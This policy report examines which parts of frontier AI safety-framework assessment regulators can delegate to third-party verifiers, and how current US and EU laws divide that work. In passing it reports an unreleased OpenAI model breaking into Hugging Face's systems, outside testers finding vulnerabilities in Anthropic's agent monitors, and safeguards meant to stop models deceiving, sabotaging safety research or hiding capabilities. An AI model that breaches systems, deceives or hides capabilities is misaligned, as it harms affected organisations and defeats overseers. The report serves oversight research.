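# Which parts of AI safety framework assessment can be delegated to third-party verifiers

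## Safety frameworks, who checks them, and what delegation means

An AI safety framework is a company's documented rules for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. These risks include biological weapons made with a model's help, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

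These documents began as voluntary promises, but governments have since built laws around them. Public authorities now need to find out whether companies keep to their frameworks and whether the frameworks are any good. Authorities often lack the staff and access to do all of that alone.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks use different terms, but most follow a similar sequence. It is easiest to see with one danger as an example, such as biological weapons, which most of the twelve frameworks cover.

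The company starts with a **risk threshold**, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

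**Capability tests** come next, to check whether a model has reached the threshold. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and tested how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. A tester who prompts carelessly will find less capability than a determined attacker would. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count contained a commitment on elicitation.

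If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies **safeguards**. At Anthropic, these include classifiers (separate AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who report ways around the protections. **Security** measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards.

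A company then decides whether all this is enough through its **internal governance**. Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy, then inform the board. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

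The last part is **incident response**. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting and triaging safety incidents, investigating and containing them, and reporting them outside the company. OpenAI published it in May 2026 as an addition to its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an account of how the company's practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

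In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that the model had met it, and that finding obliged the company to put stronger safeguards in place.

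Frameworks also vary in how much they promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. The frameworks change over time, too. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by early July. Anyone who checks a company against its own framework is therefore using a standard that the company wrote and can amend, and two companies that both pass may have promised quite different things.

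### The three parties

The *developer* is the company that trains the model and writes the framework. The *regulator* is the public authority legally responsible for overseeing it. A *third-party verifier* is an organisation other than the developer or regulator that checks a framework or how the developer carries it out. Some laws and bills provide for a government to license or designate such a body as an independent verification organization (IVO).

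According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, verifiers can repeat or examine the developer's own tests, study the problem with their own methods, or contribute specialist knowledge the developer lacks. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In early 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

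Third-party assessment has mostly been done on the developers' terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outside assessors access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A regulator who wants to rely on a verifier's report needs to know who set the terms of the assessment.

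### Following the rules and having good ones

A *compliance review* checks whether the developer did what its own framework requires. A *sufficiency judgement* is a judgement that the framework, as written and carried out, keeps risk acceptably low. Statutes and papers often call this "adequacy". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses that term, makes the same distinction and covers only compliance.

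Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to add safeguards if the score passes a set mark. It runs every test on schedule, documents the results and reports them to its board. But the test consists of written questions about microbiology, and the danger is a model that can talk a novice through laboratory work, notice mistakes and suggest fixes. The model scores below the mark, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. A compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong because the developer kept every promise, even though the framework failed at its purpose.

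Weak tests of this sort are a recognised problem. The Frontier Model Forum advises assessors to ask whether a biology test measures the ability to create a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes, and whether a cybersecurity exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. A sufficiency judgement requires answers to these technical questions and also a view on *acceptable risk*, meaning how much remaining danger people should tolerate in return for the model's benefits.

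Anthropic's history shows that missing a requirement doesn't always make testing worse. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and published a list of places where it had fallen short of the letter, which it keeps in its public log of changes (Anthropic 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, but Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation and produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

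A reviewer with a checklist would record both items as departures from the policy, but only the second bears directly on whether the company could have missed a dangerous ability. The reviewer cannot determine whether six months between tests is too long by checking against the new rule, because that is a question about sufficiency.

A developer can also publish a demanding framework and quietly neglect it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about how it is followed than almost anyone else, including the company's own board and many of its employees. They argue for compliance reviews for this reason, and think the reviews would probably improve compliance as well as reveal noncompliance. Their evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have found that employees tend to perform better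 when they expect an audit.

Anthropic's policy already provides for both kinds of scrutiny. About once a year, the company will commission a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also plans to seek outside comment on its Risk Reports, including their reasoning and the overall level of risk. The policy requires this outside comment only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot assess the conclusions.

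### What "delegation" can mean

People use the word for at least three arrangements, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

*Delegating a task* means having someone else gather or test evidence while the regulator still decides. For example, a regulator might pay a specialist laboratory to rerun a developer's biological tests and report the scores, and officials would then draw conclusions from them.

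*Delegating a decision* means letting someone else's conclusion settle the matter. A statute can do this openly by treating a verifier's certificate as proof that a framework is sufficient. It can also happen unintentionally. If a regulator receives a four-hundred-page report and employs nobody who can question it, officials will sign whatever the verifier recommends. The verifier then makes the decision, even though the regulator formally delegated only a task.

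*Delegating responsibility* goes further, because the party that hands over the work is no longer answerable for the result. If the verifier misses the danger, officials can say the assessment was never theirs, and only the verifier is left to explain the failure.

The outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports is a clear example of delegation. Reviewers may disagree with the company publicly, and Anthropic wants the public and its own employees to take their views seriously. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release a model, so a critical review would embarrass the company but could not block a release.

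The legal concept of a *non-delegable duty* helps to separate doing work from being answerable for it. Despite the name, a person under such a duty may give the work to somebody else, but remains liable if that person does it badly. The classic British example is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English*, which the House of Lords decided in 1937. A mining company had left the technical management of its pit to a qualified agent, as legislation then required, and moving haulage machinery injured a miner on his way out at the end of a shift. The company argued that it had done its part by appointing a competent manager. The Lords disagreed, holding that the duty to provide a reasonably safe system of work belonged to the employer, whoever performed it.

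That case concerned an employer's liability to a worker. Regulators are in a different position because public law has its own rules on what an agency may delegate and who can sue it, but the underlying idea still applies. A legislature can let a regulator use outside laboratories, auditors and engineers freely while requiring it to explain and defend the result. Similarly, hiring a verifier need not make a developer any less answerable for its model.

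### Why regulators look to outsiders

The first reason is expertise. To judge a biological test, an assessor has to understand both pathogens and how prompting changes a model's answers. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, society would not have to rely entirely on governments for the technical knowledge, capacity and agility the job demands. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the difficulty they describe is real.

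Verifiers' access to information matters as much, because details of security systems, training methods and safeguards are often legitimately confidential, and publishing them could help attackers. Companies in other industries already show such material to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. However, each additional party with access adds some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

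Assessments also need to be fast, because developers constantly change their models and safeguards, and an accurate audit finding can become misleading within weeks. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. A regulator that first had to recruit a specialist would struggle to meet that deadline.

Cost is the least discussed reason to delegate and possibly the most persuasive to a finance ministry. The developer can pay the verifier's fees, which rise with the hours worked, so the government does not have to fund a permanent staff of specialists. The developer also pays for the time its own employees spend on the review. Part of that cost is fixed however narrow the review is, so it weighs most on smaller companies.

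The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Delegation can make better use of the people qualified to do this work, but it does not increase their number, and regulators and verifiers would probably be hiring from the same small group.

### Where things stand

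Checking safety frameworks has become more urgent, and the frameworks keep changing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Laws and bills from 2026, including the FRONTIER Act, give part of the assessment to independent organisations. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were nearing or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI had also disclosed that an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers are also asking for legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*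 in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments.

This report examines which parts of the assessment a regulator can delegate to a third-party verifier, on what conditions, and which parts it must keep. The sharpest dispute is over whether a private body may conclude that a framework keeps risk acceptably low, or may report only whether the developer followed it. Anthropic favours a system in which third parties determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. These third parties could be national regulators or, in the shorter run, private auditors and standards bodies. Critics of the private version object that someone accountable to the public should decide how much catastrophic risk the public has to bear.

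## Dividing an assessment into separate questions

Asking whether a safety framework is any good means asking several things at once, and the person qualified to answer one of them may have nothing useful to say about the next. Before deciding who should do what, a regulator can split the assessment into six questions:

1. Does the framework contain the required elements?
2. Did the developer do what it promised?
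3. Were its tests sound, and do the results reproduce?
4. Do the safeguards perform as claimed?
5. Is the remaining risk acceptable?
6. What should follow in law?

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab's critique of New York's frontier AI law, proposes a similar split for the middle items on this list, with separate assessments of compliance, the developer's capability results, how well the safeguards withstand attack, and the framework's adequacy.

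The answers depend on one another. A promise to add safeguards, for instance, never takes effect if the developer's tests miss the dangerous ability.

### What it takes to answer them

To check whether a framework contains the required elements, a verifier needs a copy of it and a list of those elements, usually from a statute. The verifier might check whether the framework sets a threshold for biological weapons or specifies who can approve a release. METR did this kind of work when it counted the frameworks that contained a commitment on elicitation. Two careful readers should nearly always agree, and where they differ, the list is probably too vague. For instance, a rule that developers must "describe" their testing leaves open whether one sentence is enough. The answers are factual but not very informative, because a framework can include a threshold that is far too high.

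Whether the developer kept its promises is also mostly a factual question, but the evidence is inside the company. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four tiers, starting with the most general: organisation charts, board minutes and public statements; internal reports and approval emails; staff interviews and direct observation of the work; and system logs, test results and access to the models. A reviewer who sees only the first tier learns how the company intends to govern itself, but can easily miss that daily practice has drifted. Two reviewers with the same evidence should almost always agree on whether the developer kept a promise with a date or a number in it, but they may disagree about a promise to take reasonable care.

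Judging the tests involves two kinds of work. One is replication, or running the developer's tests again. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the original scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Scores also vary from run to run and can shift with small changes to a prompt or the settings, so two competent teams should get similar but not identical results. The difference matters most when a score falls just short of a threshold. The Forum says assessors usually concentrate on such results and on surprising ones.

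The other kind of work is deciding whether the test measures the right thing, since even a badly chosen test can give the same score every time. This is a technical judgement, and specialists can disagree about it in good faith. Assessors also have to find out whether anyone at the company looked at the results properly. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, repeats an account from four people familiar with OpenAI's model training, who said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

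It is easier to show that a safeguard fails than that it works. If a tester finds a prompt that gets past a classifier, others can try the same prompt, which leaves little room for dispute. If a tester finds nothing in three weeks, the safeguard may be strong, or the tester may have lacked skill or time. Two good teams can get opposite results without either making a mistake. Whether a safeguard works is partly a question of fact and partly a technical judgement about how hard a real attacker would try.

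Even a strong safeguard works only when it is running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its use of bioweapon classifiers. Attacking the classifiers would not have revealed that gap, but a record of where they were running could have. To judge whether Anthropic had kept its promises, a reviewer would also want to know whether it had committed to covering the affected chats.

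These technical answers also go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to lose value fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its protections. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who has authority to stop a release last longest.

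Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a technical question of how much danger remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades many of its claims in words. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". It rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely", but rates Anthropic's measures as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Specialists could dispute each of these grades, and better evidence would narrow their disagreements.

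But whether "somewhat likely" is good enough is a value judgment, which evidence can't settle. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A verifier can confirm that the report includes this explanation and that the reasoning is coherent. Someone who gives more weight to a catastrophe, or less to the benefits, can still reject the conclusion without making an error.

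Legal consequences depend on the earlier findings, on what the statute says and on how officials use their discretion. In their letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law. Two lawyers should agree on whether a company missed a fixed deadline, but they will agree less often on whether it misled the public. Officials who accept the same finding may still differ on whether to fine the company, negotiate or wait. These decisions involve both legal interpretation and a choice about what the public interest requires.

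### Three ways to check compliance

Before reviewers can check a promise, they have to decide what would count as keeping it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to decide this.

The easiest way to divide an assessment is to use the framework's own commitments as the questions. The reviewer grades each commitment, either as pass or fail or on a scale that allows for partial compliance. Outsiders can easily follow the results because they match the published text. However, reviewers can interpret the same commitment differently. For "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", one reviewer might accept an email to a single professor, while another might expect a panel of specialists and a written reply to each of their points.

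A second approach is to translate the framework into **controls**, specific measures that are either present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) They break this objective into five controls:

- two named team members monitor the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
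- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat models every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls for each objective and notes any that are missing. Two reviewers should agree far more often on whether a control is in place than on whether the safety case "remains accurate". But whoever chose the five controls had already made much of the judgement by deciding what accuracy requires. A company could have all five in place and still have a safety case that is wrong. Homewood and colleagues expect the developer, or a firm it hires, to draw up the controls before the review, so a regulator who relies on the results should read that list as closely as the framework.

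The third approach is to score **processes for maturity**. The reviewer rates each process on a five-level scale and compares it with a target, often level three. Suppose a developer has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds. At level one, it makes few or no forecasts. At level two, it forecasts regularly and managers take some notice. At level three, it has fully described the process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its preparedness decisions. At level five, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters.

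This suits work that a company does continuously and can do well or badly, and it shows the company what to improve. But it is expensive to set up, and organisations rarely use it to check compliance. Assessors can also disagree about which level a company has reached. For example, they might disagree about whether managers who receive every forecast but overrule most of them have "fully integrated" forecasting into their decisions.

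A review could reasonably combine the three approaches. A promise to publish a report by a certain date can be checked as written, but a promise to keep improving security probably needs controls or a maturity scale.

### Twelve clauses from one framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains clauses that need different kinds of checking. The table sorts twelve of them by the question a checker would have to answer to tell whether Anthropic had complied.

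| What Anthropic undertakes to do | Main question |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Did it keep its promise? |
| Share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Did it keep its promise? |
| Disclose each redaction in the public version | Did it keep its promise? |
| Get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for external reviewers | Did it keep its promise? |
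| Update the board every quarter on reports of noncompliance | Did it keep its promise? |
| Commission a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year | Did it keep its promise? |
| Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Were the tests sound? |
| Treat the automated research threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change | Were the tests sound? |
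| Keep classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" | Do the safeguards work? |
| Make internal attacks on its safeguards better at finding weaknesses than its public bounty programme | Do the safeguards work? |
| Try to ensure that lasting changes to its protections do not "significantly increase the level of risk" | Is the risk acceptable? |
| Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary, when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Is the risk acceptable? |

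Six of the twelve clauses concern whether Anthropic kept a promise. Two concern tests, two concern safeguards and two concern acceptable risk. None concerns required elements or legal consequences, because a checker can answer those questions only by comparing the framework with a law. The twelve clauses are a selection, so the counts don't give the proportions for the whole policy. Another reader could also classify a clause or two differently. For example, the clause on internal attacks concerns both the quality of a test and the strength of a safeguard.

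The annual third-party review would deal with the top half of the table and largely leave the bottom half alone.

Some clauses in the bottom half look more precise than they are. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling in the rate of progress and defines "doubling" in a footnote. A checker would still have to decide how fast progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the change to attribute to automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

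The clause on internal attacks sets a deadline and requires a comparison. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and declared it complete on 6 October. It had built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with several months of bounty submissions. Anyone can check the dates, but it takes an expert to assess whether Anthropic's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty hunters, as the goal also required. Anthropic planned to assess this in its own report.

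### How loose wording turns a check into a judgement

OpenAI and its critics read the same promise differently in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance.

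The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires special safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke both its framework and California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

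OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

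Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

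On the Midas Project's reading, a reviewer needs to establish only that OpenAI rated the model High and whether the safeguards were in place, both of which can be checked from records. On OpenAI's reading, the reviewer must also determine whether the model could work independently for long periods, which OpenAI itself could not measure directly. That extra condition, which the framework either omits or implies, raises a question about the science of testing that records can't settle.

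The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. OpenAI published its narrower interpretation in the safety report released with the model, and a company invites suspicion when it explains what a rule means just as the rule becomes inconvenient.

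In OpenAI's defense, its safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but treated it as High anyway. If a cautious rating automatically brings every associated duty and the risk of a fine, developers may become more reluctant to give one.

A similar argument followed in July, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Again, the company's duties depended on whether the model fit a description of an ability, which outsiders and the company could each judge separately.

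Numerical limits help, but they don't end such disputes. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher uses the Midas Project's tracking to describe a case involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about which models the rule covered rather than about the score.

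Vague wording can also have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's policy once required testers to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a more general requirement to match the effort real attackers would make, because it had found that specific methods could go out of date. The newer rule is probably closer to what matters for safety, but it is much harder to check.

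### Why checking compliance alone rewards weak promises

One developer might promise to have outside experts test its models every month, and miss a month. Another might promise to test "as appropriate" and run a single test all year. If the law requires only that developers follow their own frameworks, the first has broken the law and the second has not, even though the first has done much more testing. Because of this, the first developer's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

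Schwab makes this objection to New York's RAISE Act, which treats a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, so companies can lower their legal risk by writing frameworks that are easy to satisfy. Johnston similarly described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

There is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and expects an auditor would find Anthropic compliant because the document was designed to be easy to comply with. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which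 OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law.

Companies may have other reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on its most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation. It has also continued to publish detailed voluntary commitments, which a company concerned only with legal risk would be unlikely to do. But if the law enforces only the less detailed document, perfect compliance with it is weak evidence that the company follows the detailed one.

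Developers also have reasons other than legal risk to promise less. GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe if its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. A strict promise can therefore put pressure on the tests that trigger it, though Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

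Legislators can set minimum content for frameworks, as some laws already do to varying degrees. If every developer must name its thresholds, say how often it tests and state what it will do when a model crosses one, no developer gains an advantage by leaving these details out. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with if-then commitments. A developer that would have written that it "may" consult outside experts would instead specify when it must. They also suggest that reviewers list the commitments too vague to test, which would stop a company from presenting a page of untestable promises as a clean result.

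It is harder to decide how much detail to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats this as one of the choices California still has to make. Very general rules allow empty answers, but Anthropic's experience with its 1% rule suggests that very specific ones can keep requiring a method after researchers have abandoned it.

A content rule, even a well-judged one, can make a developer state a threshold but can't ensure that the threshold is set at the right level. xAI later released a model that lied 49% of the time on the same honesty test, just within the company's limit. A content rule could have required xAI to publish a limit and say which models it covered. But to object that the model was still too dishonest to release, a regulator would need a standard for acceptable risk, and Schwab points out that no authoritative standard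 exists yet.

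## How current laws and bills share the work between regulators and verifiers

No law in force in the United States requires anyone outside the developer to decide whether a safety framework keeps risk acceptably low. California's law requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have licensed private bodies judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. The European Union leaves that judgement to the developer first and the European Commission second.

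The table shows who answers each of the six questions under each regime. "Developer" means that the law leaves the answer to the company.

| Question | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Connecticut pilot | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework contain the required elements? | Under Secretary of Commerce | Auditor, then attorney general | State officials | Not covered | Commission |
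| Did the developer keep its promises? | Auditor, plus an IVO for the largest developers | Auditor, then attorney general | State officials | Not covered | Developer, then Commission |
| Were the tests sound? | IVO, for the largest developers | Developer | Developer | IVO, if a company hires one | Developer and outside evaluators, then Commission |
| Do the safeguards work? | IVO, for the largest developers | Developer | Developer | IVO, if a company hires one | Developer and outside evaluators, then Commission |
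| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | IVO, for the largest developers; Secretary of Commerce if a catastrophe is imminent | Developer | Developer | IVO, if a company hires one | Developer, then Commission |
| What should follow in law? | Secretary of Commerce, attorneys general, courts | Attorney general, courts | State officials, courts | Courts, in private lawsuits | Commission, EU courts |

California also passed two laws in 2026 about verifiers themselves, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither changes who answers these questions for the state.

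### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no vote recorded by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers have all the duties of large ones, plus additional duties.

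A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The bill lists the topics these requirements must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity, incident response and the use of third parties to test both risks and safeguards. The Under Secretary would decide how demanding the requirements are.

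#### Two kinds of outside review

Section 4(c) requires every large developer to hire a third party once a year to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor also describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The bill does not define "substantially", so an auditor could probably pass a company that finished one round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did.

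Section 5 requires a harder assessment, but only for very large developers. They must retain a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

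This test has no upper limit on risk. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year. If the IVO also expects the model to save a hundred lives a year by speeding up medical research, the model would pass on a simple reading of the test. Many people would still refuse to let a company take that chance. The bill doesn't specify whether the IVO should treat one large disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or whether it should count benefits that a competitor's safer model would have provided anyway. Unless regulations settle these points, the IVO will have to make its own value judgements. The next section discusses whether it is legitimate for a private body to make them.

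The Under Secretary would have some control over these judgements through licensing. An applicant must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The licensed private body would then apply the approved methods to particular companies.

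IVOs decide how often to report, but must report at least every six months. They send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one that reproduces earlier findings. This provides a legal basis for back-checks, though the bill doesn't require any.

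Two outside parties, the auditor and the IVO, would each check whether a very large developer followed its framework. The bill has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

An IVO faces a greater risk from the regulator than from the courts. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified fail to meet the acceptable-risk standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But nobody can sue an IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

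#### Whether the IVO's recommendations bind the developer

As written, section 5 does not require a developer to make the changes its IVO recommends. The IVO's report lists "corrective actions recommended" to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The developer then has 14 days to describe in writing the steps it "has taken or intends to take" to implement them. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The developer must include that opinion in a summary it sends to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

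A developer that skips any of these steps faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill also penalises developers that refuse access or misrepresent the facts in their summary. A developer faces no penalty for receiving an unfavourable opinion, or for replying on time that it disagrees and will change nothing.

Some evidence supports a stricter reading. Section 5(b) mentions "corrective action obligations", which suggests that the drafters thought they had created some. The phrase about implementing the recommendations could also imply that the developer has to implement them. However, the licensing rules are evidence against it, because they protect an IVO's licence when a developer fails to make a recommended fix, so the drafters expected this to happen in some cases.

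The Under Secretary could use regulation to make some of the IVO's recommendations binding, such as fixes to a safeguard that the IVO has shown to be broken, and leave others as advice. Section 3(c)(4) calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Without such rules, a developer could keep selling a model after its IVO had concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. The developer would be under real pressure, because it would have to publish a redacted version of the report and would face questions from officials, customers and journalists, but it would have no legal duty to stop.

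#### Who can stop a model

Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, and only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement, and the bill doesn't oblige the Secretary to act on a referral.

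In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days before completing a full assessment. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can challenge a final order in federal court. The orders can cover training and internal use as well as release. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

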